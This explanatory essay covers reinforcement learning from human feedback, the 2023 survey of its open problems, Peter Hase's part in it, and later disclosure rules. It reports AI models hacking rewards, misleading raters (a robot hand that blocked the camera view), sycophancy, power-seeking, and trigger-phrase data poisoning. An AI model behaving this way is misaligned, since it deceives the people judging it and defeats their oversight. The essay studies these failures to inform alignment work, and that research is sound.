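# Peter Hase and the 2023 survey "Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback"

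## How RLHF works, and Hase's part in the 2023 survey

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a way of training an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. By 2023 it was the main method developers used to turn raw language models into products such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2-Chat. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023), released in July of that year, draws on more than 250 papers to survey the ways RLHF goes wrong. It sorts the problems by the stage of training at which they arise, separates those that better methods could address from those that RLHF cannot fully solve, and lists details that companies ought to disclose. Of its 32 authors, 25 "contributed to writing and planning the paper", including Peter Hase, then a doctoral student at the University of North Carolina (UNC) at Chapel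 Hill. Little else is on record about his contribution.

### The three steps

RLHF has its roots in revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that an actor's behavior is evidence of its goals. It is useful in machine learning because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer and writing thousands of good answers by hand is slow, but most people can read two answers and pick the better one.

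The developer of a chatbot starts from a base model, a network that has learned to continue text from the web. If a user asks why their bread comes out dense, the base model may answer, or it may add three more questions in the style of a baking forum. RLHF is meant to make a useful answer likely.

The first step is collecting human feedback. The base model writes two replies. Reply A suggests that the dough needed longer to rise and explains how to check. Reply B is a cheerful paragraph on the history of sourdough. A paid rater reads both and picks A. In plain notation, the survey's first equation is:

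(1) xᵢ ∼ π_θ,  yᵢ = f(H, xᵢ, εᵢ)

π is the policy, meaning the system in training viewed as a rule for choosing outputs, and θ stands for its parameters. The policy produces each example xᵢ, here the pair of replies. H is the human, εᵢ is random noise such as a lapse of attention, and the function f gives the feedback yᵢ, here "A".

The notation assumes a single human whose desires fit some reward function, a rule that gives every output a score. Casper and colleagues use this formulation because it is standard, but they explain in an appendix why it is wrong. Their alternative draws raters from a population, lets a rater's feedback depend on the context, and adds a separate term for what the rater sees, which may be only part of the situation.

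A person cannot rate every reply the chatbot will produce in training, so the second step builds a stand-in. The reward model is a network that reads a reply and outputs a number, and its training pushes those numbers toward agreement with the raters' choices:

(2) L(D, φ) = Σᵢ ℓ(r_φ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ_r(φ)

D is the set of examples with their feedback, r_φ is the reward model with parameters φ, and ℓ measures how poorly its scores match a given judgment. The last term, λ_r, is a regularizer, typically used to discourage overfitting. Training adjusts φ to make the total as small as possible.

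Equation 2 leaves the choice of ℓ open. For comparisons such as A against B, the usual choice rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in reward into the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a 50% probability that the rater picks A. A one-point lead for A raises this to about 73%, and a three-point lead to about 95%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the rater's choice. With A one point ahead, the loss increases by 0.31 if the rater picks A and by 1.31 if the rater picks B, so a reward model that repeatedly gives the rejected reply the higher score ends up with a high loss.

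The formula uses only the difference between two replies' scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change its predictions. If 73 out of 100 raters pick reply A, the best-fitting gap is about one point, whether each rater was unsure or the raters were split into two groups with firm, opposing preferences.

In the third step the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The quantity to maximize is:

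(3) R(θ_new) = E[ r_φ(x) + λ_p(θ, θ_new, x) ],  with x ∼ π_θ_new

E means the average over replies from the new policy. The term λ_p is usually a penalty for drifting from the base model, so it is negative. A common version divides the probability that the new policy gives a reply by the probability that the base model gives it, then multiplies the logarithm of that ratio by a constant to get the size of the penalty. If the base model writes reply A once in a thousand tries and the new policy writes it once in ten, the ratio is 100 and its natural logarithm is about 4.6. With a constant of 0.1, the penalty is 0.46. If the reward model scores the reply at 2, the penalty lowers that to 1.54. Averaged over the new policy's replies, the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

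Casper and colleagues report that without the penalty, language models often learn to output nonsense. The reward model is least accurate on text unlike anything its raters judged, and a policy trained without the penalty tends to produce such text. Developers usually deal with this by collecting fresh comparisons on the new policy's replies and repeating the steps.

### The argument in early 2023

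The modern form of RLHF dates to a 2017 paper whose first author, Paul Christiano, worked on it at OpenAI. By January 2023, people concerned with AI risk were arguing about whether that work had done more harm than good. One complaint was that RLHF brought dangerous capabilities closer by making AI systems more useful and profitable. Another was that it hid problems, because a model that has learned not to look bad is harder to diagnose.

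Christiano still defended the work. Casper and colleagues quote him calling RLHF a "basic solution" that would make it easier to "productively work on more challenging alignment problems" (alignment means making AI systems do what people intend). They give two examples of the harder work: debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and recursive reward modeling, in which AI systems help people do the judging. Both involve learning from expensive human evaluations, which many researchers before 2017 had thought impractical. That part had to work first, and Christiano expected to learn more from building the system and watching it fail than from predicting the failures. But he did not count every improvement to RLHF as progress on alignment, and he wanted researchers to show which important failure each project addressed.

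Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, in *Compendium of problems with RLHF* (2023), was less reassured. The post lists twenty numbered problems after a "Problem 0", which is that RLHF is confusing. Even junior alignment researchers, Segerie included, had taken it for a fairly good solution. The post also acknowledges an early success, in which a simulated robot learned to backflip from about 900 human judgments and did it more elegantly than with a reward function that researchers had spent two hours writing.

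Segerie expected some of these problems to fade as models improved, such as ordinary mistakes and the tendency to repeat a few stock phrasings. Others seemed likely to get worse, including deception, since a model rewarded whenever a person presses "approve" can earn reward by deceiving that person. The post also retells Christiano's story of an OpenAI model trained to produce text with positive sentiment. After too much optimization, the model steered every prompt toward a wedding party, the subject it had settled on as most positive. The penalty in equation 3 is meant to limit this kind of drift, but Segerie complained that choosing its size "feels arbitrary". Segerie estimated that the human feedback behind ChatGPT cost about $1 million, and noted that the product still failed in simple ways.

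Segerie admitted that the list is uneven and that two or three underlying problems would have been better than twenty, but was too confused to find them. Some entries are general worries about advanced AI that no existing technique, including RLHF, had resolved. One is corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it or shut it down.

Segerie became a coauthor of the survey, and the team paid particular attention to the post when designing it. Much of the post's list is recognizable in the survey, including fallible raters, the cost of feedback, loss of variety in outputs and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The survey has no separate heading for corrigibility. The largest change is that the survey arranges problems by the three steps and the joint training of reward model and policy, so a reader can see which part of the process would have to change.

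### Who wrote the survey

According to the contributions statement, Stephen Casper and Xander Davies "served as the central writers and organizers." Another 25 people, from Claudia Shi to Peter Hase, "contributed to writing and planning the paper", and the other five, including David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, were advisors. Hase is 27th of the 32 names on the title page, last before the advisors. The statement does not assign sections to anyone in the group of 25, so we cannot tell from it whether Hase drafted a page, commented on an outline or did something in between.

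Hase may have written the survey's paragraph on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and model editing, since it covers Hase's specialty and cites a 2023 paper by Hase. But any of the writers could have added the citation. The paragraph cites the paper, along with three others, for the idea that a better understanding of a model's internal mechanisms can help people change the facts it has stored, and the paper doesn't fit that claim well.

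Earlier researchers had used causal tracing to find the layers of a language model where a fact seemed to be stored, and had then successfully edited the fact there. Hase and coauthors at UNC and Google tested whether the tracing results explained why the edits worked. In about a fifth of cases, tracing pointed to later layers, but editing early layers still worked better. Across individual facts, the correlation between where tracing located a fact and where editing worked best was "just zero", as Hase later put it in an interview. The paper is therefore a reason to doubt a simple version of the idea for which the survey cites it. This is weak evidence about whether Hase wrote that part of the survey, and the survey's claims are best treated as belonging to its authors jointly.

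### Hase's own account

After finishing the doctorate in 2024, Hase began a residency at Anthropic and applied for academic jobs while there. In *Research Statement*, the main document of that application, Hase describes work on interpretability, model editing and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge). The survey does not appear in the application, and RLHF comes up once, in passing, as one of the methods that have enabled models to explain their answers in words.

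The application also presents three significant publications. The first, from 2020, tested whether popular explanation methods help people predict what a model will do, and found that most did not. The second is the paper on locating and editing facts. The third is *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a 175-page research agenda from 2024 with about forty authors.

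The third choice is the informative one because the agenda resembles the survey. Both are long collaborative inventories of unsolved problems, and they share seven authors, including Casper and Krueger. In the agenda, though, Hase could point to a specific contribution, the section on tools for interpreting and explaining what models do, which Hase developed with Miles Turpin. The section has eight pages and 17 recommended research questions. Its criticisms include one of the enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features. According to Hase's summary, sparse autoencoders do not yet control a model's behavior better than giving it instructions does. The author list marks Hase as having made a "major contribution", and Hase puts the section number next to the agenda's title in *Papers + Code*, a list of publications.

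An applicant who can list only three papers will pick ones where their own contribution is clear, so Hase's omission of the survey is consistent with a modest role in it. This is weak evidence, though. He may also have left it out because it lay outside the interpretability work on which he was building an academic career.

Hase has mentioned the survey in public at least once. A 2024 news item on Hase's home page lists it as an "Outstanding Paper Finalist" in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, the journal that published it, without commenting on its contents. The page's entries for 2023 include four other new papers but not the survey, and none of the talks listed there has RLHF in its title. Hase also does not discuss the survey in the comments gathered in *All of Peter Hase's Comments + Replies*, from the forum LessWrong.

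The best source for Hase's opinion is his interview with Daniel Filan, *35 - Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024). In more than two hours, they never discuss the survey and talk only briefly about RLHF. Hase recalled that when chatbots trained with RLHF began to explain their reasoning in words, some experts thought the problem of explaining AI was nearly solved, but that further studies showed otherwise.

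Near the end, Filan noted that models trained on easy science questions had done well on difficult ones, and asked whether good behavior would carry over in the same way. Hase agreed that learning facts and learning human values "just feel like different things", and that training might put less pressure on a model to learn the values. Hase wanted to see this tested by giving a reward model incomplete information about what people care about, then checking its behavior in cases where somebody has carefully worked out whether an action did harm. This is close to the survey's subject, but Hase offered it as a direction for research and did not judge RLHF itself.

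According to his Schmidt Sciences staff page, Hase has since become a Senior Science Associate there and a Visiting Research Scientist at Stanford. At Schmidt Sciences, he works on the interpretability and trustworthy AI programs.

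## The survey's tractable and fundamental problems

The survey lists 23 problems with RLHF. It labels 13 of them tractable, meaning that better methods could reasonably address them within RLHF, and 10 fundamental, meaning that overcoming them would take "a method that is no longer a form of RLHF". Casper and colleagues want developers to keep working on the tractable problems. For the fundamental ones, they say developers should either not use RLHF or add other safety measures to make up for its failures.

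The table lists all 23 problems in shortened form. Appendix B of the survey explains the labels and calls five of them "marginal", which the table also shows.

| Stage | Problem | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Finding representative evaluators and getting good feedback from them | Tractable |
| Human feedback | Evaluators with harmful biases and opinions | Tractable |
| Human feedback | Evaluators who poison the data | Tractable |
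| Human feedback | Simple mistakes from limited time, attention or care | Tractable (marginal) |
| Human feedback | Evaluators who see only part of the situation | Tractable |
| Human feedback | Biases from the way developers collect examples | Tractable |
| Human feedback | People cannot judge difficult tasks well | Fundamental |
| Human feedback | People can be misled | Fundamental |
| Human feedback | Cost against quality of feedback | Fundamental |
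| Human feedback | Richness against efficiency of feedback | Fundamental |
| Reward model | Evaluating a reward model is difficult and expensive | Tractable |
| Reward model | A reward function represents one person's values poorly | Fundamental (marginal) |
| Reward model | A single reward function cannot represent a diverse society | Fundamental |
| Reward model | Reward models misgeneralize, even from correct labels | Fundamental (marginal) |
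| Reward model | Optimizing an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking | Fundamental |
| Policy | Reinforcement learning is hard to do effectively | Tractable |
| Policy | Adversaries can exploit policies | Tractable (marginal) |
| Policy | The pretrained model brings in biases | Tractable |
| Policy | Training reduces the variety of outputs (mode collapse) | Tractable |
| Policy | Policies misgeneralize, even from correct rewards | Fundamental (marginal) |
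| Policy | Optimal agents tend to seek power | Fundamental |
| Joint training | Training both models together shifts the data they learn from | Tractable |
| Joint training | Efficiency against overfitting by the policy | Tractable |

Eight of the ten fundamental problems come from collecting human judgments and turning them into a score. Reinforcement learning was unstable and hard to reproduce in 2023, but Casper and colleagues thought engineers could improve it. They were less hopeful about human approval as a target. Their evidence dates from mid-2023 or earlier and comes from models much weaker than those of 2026.

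### Judging the outputs

RLHF rewards what people recognize as good. If raters can't tell a sound proof from a flawed one, their choices carry no information about soundness, and the reward model learns to reward whatever did sway them, such as neat formatting. Hiring more raters helps when their errors are random, because random errors tend to cancel out, but not when they all accept the same flawed step.

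The survey's main number on this point comes from an experiment at OpenAI. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked paid labelers to find faults in summaries that covered one aspect of a longer passage. The writers of some summaries had deliberately included a serious, hard-to-spot flaw and recorded what it was. Other labelers, with no time limit, found the planted flaw 27% of the time, and 45% of the time when they could also read eight critiques written by a model.

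Casper and colleagues write that people in the study by Saunders and colleagues missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. The proportion is right, but people, not a model, had written the summaries with the planted flaws. Saunders and colleagues say that finding the flaws "isn't actually a hard task for human labelers", who took up to about ten minutes over it. The result therefore fits the survey's tractable problem of careless evaluators at least as well as its fundamental problem of evaluating difficult tasks. One can still argue that people who miss this much on an easy task will miss more on a hard one, and other work cited in the survey suggests the same. Neil Perry and coauthors found in 2022 that programmers overlooked security holes introduced by AI coding assistants.

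The labelers were also too generous to summaries that a model had written. Without help, they found something to criticize in 54% of these summaries and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. When they could see the model's critiques, they found something to criticize in 78%, and the average rating was 4.9. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extra criticisms were nitpicking. But for the trap summaries, whose writers could check the criticisms, the share the writers accepted as valid hardly changed (73% without help and 71% with it).

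An appendix to the same paper uses ideas from complexity theory to explain which tasks a model can learn from human judgment. Human demonstrations can teach only tasks that people can do, while human evaluations can also teach tasks where people can check an answer but not find it. For harder tasks, people need help checking answers, perhaps from a second model that points out flaws. Casper and colleagues list such help among the ways to improve RLHF, yet they say that solving this problem would mean no longer using human feedback as RLHF does. They don't specify how much help a rater can have before the method stops being RLHF, and whether the problem is "fundamental" depends on the answer.

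Being misled is a separate problem for raters because the policy makes it worse. If raters slightly prefer a confident reply about dense bread ("your yeast is dead") to a careful one that gives three possible causes, the reward model learns that preference. Reinforcement learning then makes the confident tone more common, whether or not the yeast is dead. Nobody has to design the deception, because training tries out many replies and reinforces those that raise approval, including ones that do so only because the rater is wrong. By 2023 researchers had seen RLHF-trained models sound confident when wrong, and had found that this could earn them better feedback. According to Appendix B, human fallibility can't be fully overcome, "especially against optimization pressure from the learned policy".

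### What a comparison leaves out

Better feedback costs more. A rater who reads a forty-message conversation could have judged many single replies in the same time, so developers with a fixed budget must collect fewer judgments or leave out long conversations. Either way, RLHF will tend to work less well on long conversations. Companies with tight budgets are also tempted to use free feedback from their own users, which can be biased or even poisoned.

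The form of the feedback involves a similar choice. A comparison is quick to give but yields only one bit of information, and Saunders and colleagues note that people typically spend several minutes producing it. Numerical ratings measure how good a reply is, but raters use the scale differently and the order of the examples affects their scores. Corrections take effort and skill. Written comments carry the most information but are difficult to turn into a reward, and as of mid-2023 nobody had done so for a large language model's reward model.

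Casper and colleagues show what comparisons lose with a small example. An evaluator always sees option A as worth 1. The same evaluator sees option B as worth 10 in 40% of cases, and overlooks its value in the other 60%, scoring it 0. A therefore wins 60% of comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap that best fits this is:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

B's average value, even by the evaluator's own estimates, is:

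0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4

The reward model scores A higher, so a policy that maximizes its score will choose A, although B is worth four times as much on average. If the zeros are oversights, B's true average is even higher. More data of the same kind won't fix this, because the gap of 0.41 depends only on how often A wins. The comparisons would come out the same even if B were worth 1,000 in the good cases.

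Casper and colleagues describe the result as a policy with high median performance instead of a high average. This is true in the example, where A's median is 1 and B's is 0, but only loosely true in general. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) later gave the exact rule in *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan and Hadfield-Menell also coauthored the survey). With unlimited data, the standard method ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that here means an option's average chance of winning a comparison. If the unseen influences on people's judgments vary in the same way for every option, this ranking usually matches the ranking by average value. In the example, the influences vary differently, since A's value never changes and B's changes a great deal. The same paper proves that no method using only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value.

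### One score for many people

Even one person's preferences are hard to represent with a reward function. Someone may want a two-line answer at work and a long one at home, and may want neither a year later. If the data record only the reply and the judgment, the reward model cannot distinguish these situations. It also relies on assumptions about how people choose, and if those are wrong, it infers the wrong goals. Some researchers cited in the survey doubt that any reward function can capture what a person wants.

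Evaluators also disagree with each other. Three papers from 2020 to 2022 reported that pairs of evaluators, or an evaluator and a researcher, agreed on between 63% and 77% of judgments. Choosing between two replies at random would produce 50% agreement. The usual methods treat all of this disagreement as noise, so they favor the majority's preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on the preferences of its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. The wealthier customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This slightly improves the chatbot for most users, but poorer students miss information they need to pay for college.

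The survey counts selecting representative evaluators as a tractable problem. OpenAI had reported that roughly half of its evaluators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were aged 25 to 34. A developer can recruit a more representative group, but RLHF as usually practiced will still reduce the group's judgments to one score, which Casper and colleagues call a fundamental problem.

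The alternative model of feedback in their Appendix A makes room for these complications. Without its indices, the equation is:

(4) Hˢ, Hᶠ ∼ ΔH,  x ∼ s(π_θ, Hˢ, cˢ),  y = f(v(π_θ, x), Hᶠ, cᶠ)

ΔH is a population of possible participants, from which Hˢ and Hᶠ are drawn. Hˢ helps produce an example, perhaps by chatting with the model, and Hᶠ judges it. They act in contexts cˢ and cᶠ, respectively. The process s produces the example, and the function v determines what Hᶠ sees of it. The other symbols have the same meaning as in equation 1.

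The function v matters in a case the survey takes from Victoria Krakovna and coauthors. People judged a robotic hand from flat images of a three-dimensional scene, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object so that it looked like it was reaching for the object. Here x is the scene and v(x) is the image. Casper and colleagues class the problem of partial views as tractable because developers can show evaluators everything the policy observes, although making that information easy to understand may be hard. Developers could also show evaluators more than the output, such as readings from interpretability tools.

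Equation 4 has no noise term. In equation 1, a dissenting judgment could only be noise, but in equation 4 it can come from a different person, or from the same person on a different day. This describes the source of feedback better, but it gives developers no method for combining the judgments of people who want different things.

### Learning the wrong rule, and exploiting the score

A reward model can learn to reward the wrong thing even when every label is correct. If the better replies in its training data also happen to be longer, rewarding accuracy and rewarding length may fit the data equally well. The difference appears only when the model scores a long reply that is wrong.

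The policy can make the same kind of mistake when every reward is correct. If all the training questions have answers, a policy that has learned "answer correctly when you can" will behave just like one that has learned "always answer" until a user asks a question nobody can answer. Casper and colleagues cite a scenario in which an RLHF-trained system learns to pursue the process that generates rewards instead of the intended goal. They call both problems fundamental because a finite sample can't perfectly represent an unlimited range of situations, and real use always differs from training.

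Reward hacking turns small errors of this sort into large ones. A reward model might score 990 of 1,000 possible replies correctly, none of them above 5, but give an 8 to the other ten, which are worthless. It would be right 99% of the time, but a policy that maximized its score would produce only the worthless replies. The theory available in 2023 suggested that reward hacking is normal. Joar Skalse and coauthors had shown that unhackable proxies are very rare in complex environments, and Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had proved that one should expect hacking by default under mild conditions. In experiments by Alexander Pan and coauthors, more capable agents were more likely to hack their rewards.

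The last fundamental problem is that an agent with more resources or influence can do better at almost any task, so reinforcement learning can favor gaining them. The survey suggests that a question-answering model might learn to steer people away from topics it handles poorly. Of the ten fundamental problems, this one has the weakest support. The underlying theorems are about agents that maximize reward perfectly, which trained chatbots don't do. The survey's other example is sycophancy, but raters' preference for agreement explains that more simply. Appendix B justifies calling the problem fundamental in a single sentence, on the grounds that power is useful to agents. That reason would apply to any reinforcement learning system, with or without human feedback.

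### How firm the division is

Casper and colleagues call the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems "soft", and Appendix B shows why. They class simple human mistakes as tractable because better working conditions and quality checks would reduce them, while admitting that such mistakes "can never fully be overcome". They write that better data would also reduce misgeneralization by a reward model, but they label that problem fundamental because it can't disappear entirely. An earlier version of the survey classed it as tractable, for totals of 14 tractable and nine fundamental problems. Both labels are defensible, but "tractable" is based here on whether developers can reduce a problem and "fundamental" on whether they can eliminate it.

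Classifying adversarial weakness as tractable seems optimistic. By 2023, researchers had beaten superhuman Go programs with opponents built to exploit them, and users were regularly getting around chatbots' safety training with crafted prompts. According to Appendix B, developers can address this weakness with robust optimization, but certified robustness, a guarantee that no attack of a given kind will succeed, had proved intractable in practice for realistic attacks. If a problem counts as tractable when partial progress is possible, several of the problems classified as fundamental would qualify too.

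The diversity problem also fits the definition poorly, but for the opposite reason. Appendix B calls its classification as fundamental "trivial" and says that the limit belongs to AI alignment itself. A developer who replaced RLHF with another method would still have to decide whose values the system should follow, so "fundamental" here doesn't mean that an alternative to RLHF would do better.

A developer cannot tell from a visible failure whether the underlying problem is tractable or fundamental. Sycophancy appears in the survey under evaluators' biases, which are tractable, and under misled evaluators and power-seeking, which are fundamental. Choosing better evaluators might remove some of it, but the rest would remain as long as agreeing with evaluators wins their approval.

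One sentence in the preprint's Appendix B reverses the division by saying that fundamental problems "could be fully addressed with RLHF". The word "not" is almost certainly missing, since the survey's discussion section says that RLHF can't fully solve them. Casper likewise wrote in a September 2023 summary that these problems "must be avoided or compensated for".

I read "fundamental" as a warning about where improvements will stop, which may be a long way off. *Position* (2025), a theoretical paper on trade-offs in RLHF, argues that current systems have "vast room for improvement" before they reach such limits, though it doesn't test how close any of them are. It also warns that developers could use impossibility results as an excuse for biased systems.

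### Defense in depth

Since no improvement to RLHF would remove the fundamental problems, Casper and colleagues recommend defense in depth, which means using several safety measures that are unlikely to fail in the same way. They compare it to stacking slices of Swiss cheese so that one slice covers another's holes. Developers would still use RLHF, but would also train models against inputs designed to cause bad behavior, watch for abnormal inputs, test for dangerous capabilities, and study models' internal workings. Casper noted in the September summary that developers' internal safety evaluations, one such measure, had missed many failures of deployed chatbots.

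The arithmetic depends on the failures being independent. If two checks each miss one harmful reply in ten and their misses are unrelated, one harmful reply in a hundred gets past both. But if both miss the same replies, one in ten still gets through.

Developers usually test an RLHF reward model by training a policy on it and asking people to judge the results. The test relies on the same human approval as the training, so raters can miss the same flaw both times. Replacing the human judges with AI changes the errors but doesn't make them independent of human ones, because the AI has learned from text that people wrote. It can also add errors of its own. In two experiments cited in the survey, people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10% and 46% of the time. Somebody also still has to make sure that the AI giving the feedback is aligned. Many of the 23 problems affect machine learning in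 general, and Casper and colleagues concede that "it may be hard to find safety methods with uncorrelated failures".

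## The survey's disclosure and auditing proposals, and what developers disclose now

Outsiders need to know how a developer trained and tested its model to check any claim that its safety measures fail independently of each other. Casper and colleagues therefore list 11 details that companies should share with the public, with auditors or with both when they use RLHF for high-stakes applications. By late 2026, laws in the European Union and California covered about half of the list fairly directly. Developers still said little publicly about the other half, which deals with the human feedback itself.

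### Why disclose

Casper and colleagues give three reasons for transparency. Disclosing details of a large training run shows what checks the company considers adequate. Publishing its efforts to reduce risk gives the company an incentive to make them and helps outsiders hold it accountable. Researchers also need to see what developers do to tell whether RLHF's problems are shrinking, which Casper and colleagues call the reason most relevant to the survey. For example, if companies stop publishing how often their evaluators agree, outsiders can't tell whether agreement has improved.

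A reader on the forum LessWrong asked whether any of this was truer of RLHF than of other safety methods, and suspected it wasn't, since the same reasoning would apply to all of them. One of the survey's authors agreed that the main benefits of transparency aren't unique to RLHF, but said that some items on the list are specific to it. I count six: the choice of evaluators, the choice of examples, the type of feedback, quality control, the reward model's loss function and the reward model's evaluation. The other five would apply to almost any large model.

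Casper and colleagues accept that publishing details critical to a model's capabilities could help others build dangerous systems. They argue that a company can often describe a safety measure without revealing anything a competitor could implement. Where it can't, it should show the details privately to auditors. The public then has to trust the auditors rather than the company, and the survey doesn't specify who should choose them or what they may publish.

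The survey's authors mention several things governments could do, including requiring independent audits and blocking a model's release until it meets critical standards, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with new treatments. But they considered "more specific policy prescriptions" beyond their scope, so they don't say which companies a rule should cover, what form the disclosures should take or what should happen to a company that refuses. They note that the US Federal Trade Commission had asked OpenAI similar questions in 2023, though only after problems with ChatGPT.

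### The eleven items

The survey lists five items under human feedback. The first is a description of pretraining and its data, which could reveal biases the model had before any rater saw its replies.

Casper and colleagues also propose that companies disclose how they chose and trained their evaluators, which bears on whether the evaluators might be malicious, unrepresentative or unable to do the task well. Such disclosures have been useful. OpenAI reported in 2022 that it selected evaluators partly for their agreement with its own researchers, which let Casper and colleagues point out that the company's preferences were shaping the data from the start. Anthropic reported that 68% of the evaluators it hired were white, from an initial pool that was 82% white.

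Companies should also explain how they picked the examples that people judged. This would show whether the examples resembled real use and included enough hostile inputs. If the examples came from a public app, the company should describe its defenses against poisoning. In one possible attack, an evaluator prefers the harmful reply whenever a certain phrase appears, and the model learns to misbehave in response to that phrase.

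The type of feedback matters because simple comparisons don't record how much better one reply is than another. The last item in the group covers quality control and how consistently evaluators agree. Evaluators paid by the example have a reason to rush, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that people doing this kind of work increasingly use chatbots to do it.

Two items concern the reward model. The first is its loss function and an account of how the company modeled disagreement among raters. If 73 of 100 raters prefer reply A, these would show whether the company treated the other 27 as noise. The second is a report on the reward model's evaluation, which should include red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model fail) and could show that it gives high scores to bad replies.

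The one item on the policy is a similar report on the trained system, with tests for risky capabilities such as deceiving a human. The remaining three cover what the survey calls systemic safety measures: internal and external audits, the risks and failures the company expects, and its plans for monitoring and correcting problems after release. These three disclosures would reveal known dangers and show whether anyone is prepared for new ones.

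The list is more useful as a set of questions than as a standard. Several items call for "a report" without specifying what an adequate one contains, so a company could meet the item on consistency by publishing a single agreement rate.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models in August 2025. Their developers must keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. Annex XI requires this documentation to cover training methods, the main design choices, what the model is designed to optimize for, and how the developer obtained and selected its data. A regulator could plausibly use this requirement to ask for a loss function or an account of how a company recruits raters, although the Act mentions neither. The public gets much less, mainly a summary of the training content. Developers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic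 risk must also carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents.

A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies that had signed the code were slightly more transparent than those that hadn't. But most of the difference came from disclosures about matters such as usage policies, which reveal little about training.

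California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a narrower target. Its author first proposed a stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The governor then convened a working group on frontier models. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, SB 53 was meant to carry out the group's recommendations with "a very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency".

The law requires every developer of a frontier model to publish a report when it releases the model, covering basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say whether outside evaluators took part. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card (the document many developers publish with a new model) can satisfy these requirements, and that companies may redact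 trade secrets and security details.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework. It must explain how they use outside assessors, respond to critical incidents and manage the risks of using models internally, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Some disclosure under SB 53 is private, as Casper and colleagues had suggested for sensitive details. According to the California Legislature's analysis, summaries of the risks from internal use go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

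None of these duties mentions raters, feedback or reward models. Each company writes its own framework, so the commitments can be weak. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the company had supplemented its main safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that places no binding limits on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

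### What companies publish

The Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators, each with a definition and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. In 2025 the average score for 13 companies was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. The team had replaced many indicators, made some harder and added companies, which may explain part of the fall. But some companies had also stopped disclosing certain information. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer disclosed its training compute.

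Wan and colleagues found companies most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the effects of that use. Companies publish many evaluations of finished models, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so a reader can't tell how much of a good score comes from memorization. IBM scored 95, so extensive disclosure is possible, at least for a company that sells mainly to businesses. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36.

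Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 fits this pattern. Most of its more than 100 pages are about tests of the finished models. A short passage describes crowd workers, who choose between replies and try to provoke bad ones, but it doesn't give their demographics or how often they agreed. Anthropic had published more on those points in 2022.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) goes further than a system card. It sets out a chain of claims for why the risk from Anthropic's models is low, including one about the training processes and several about monitoring, and discusses ways the argument could fail. Anthropic also volunteered some embarrassing facts. Those listed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* include training directly on misaligned behavior during a production run and exposing models' written reasoning to pressure from grading, which can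 teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader. Neither admission fits neatly under any of the survey's 11 items, which assume human raters and a reward model and so don't cover some of the ways developers in 2026 can get training wrong.

The table compares the survey's items with the law and with what the leading developers usually make public.

| Item | Legal duty in late 2026 | Usual public disclosure |
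|---|---|---|
| Pretraining process and data | EU: documentation for regulators and a public summary | Little beyond the summary |
| Choice and training of evaluators | None specific; EU regulators can ask how developers obtained data | Mostly undisclosed |
| Choice of examples and defenses against poisoning | None specific; EU regulators can ask how developers selected data | Mostly undisclosed |
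| Type of feedback | EU: training methods, for regulators | Volunteered in general terms |
| Quality control and agreement between evaluators | None specific | Mostly undisclosed |
| Loss function and treatment of disagreement | EU: main design choices, for regulators | Mostly undisclosed |
| Reward model evaluation | None specific | Mostly undisclosed |
| Policy evaluation | EU: results for regulators; California: public summaries on catastrophic risk | Many more results volunteered, with thin methods |
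| Audits and red teaming | EU: adversarial testing; California: public account of outside evaluators' role | Some full reviews volunteered |
| Expected risks and failures | EU: assessment of systemic risks; California: public summaries and framework | Further detail volunteered |
| Monitoring and correction | EU: incident reports; California: public framework and incident reports to the state | Further detail volunteered |

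The general items have the firmest legal backing. European regulators may be able to get some of the information covered by the six items specific to RLHF, but the public mostly has to rely on what companies choose to disclose.

### What an auditor saw

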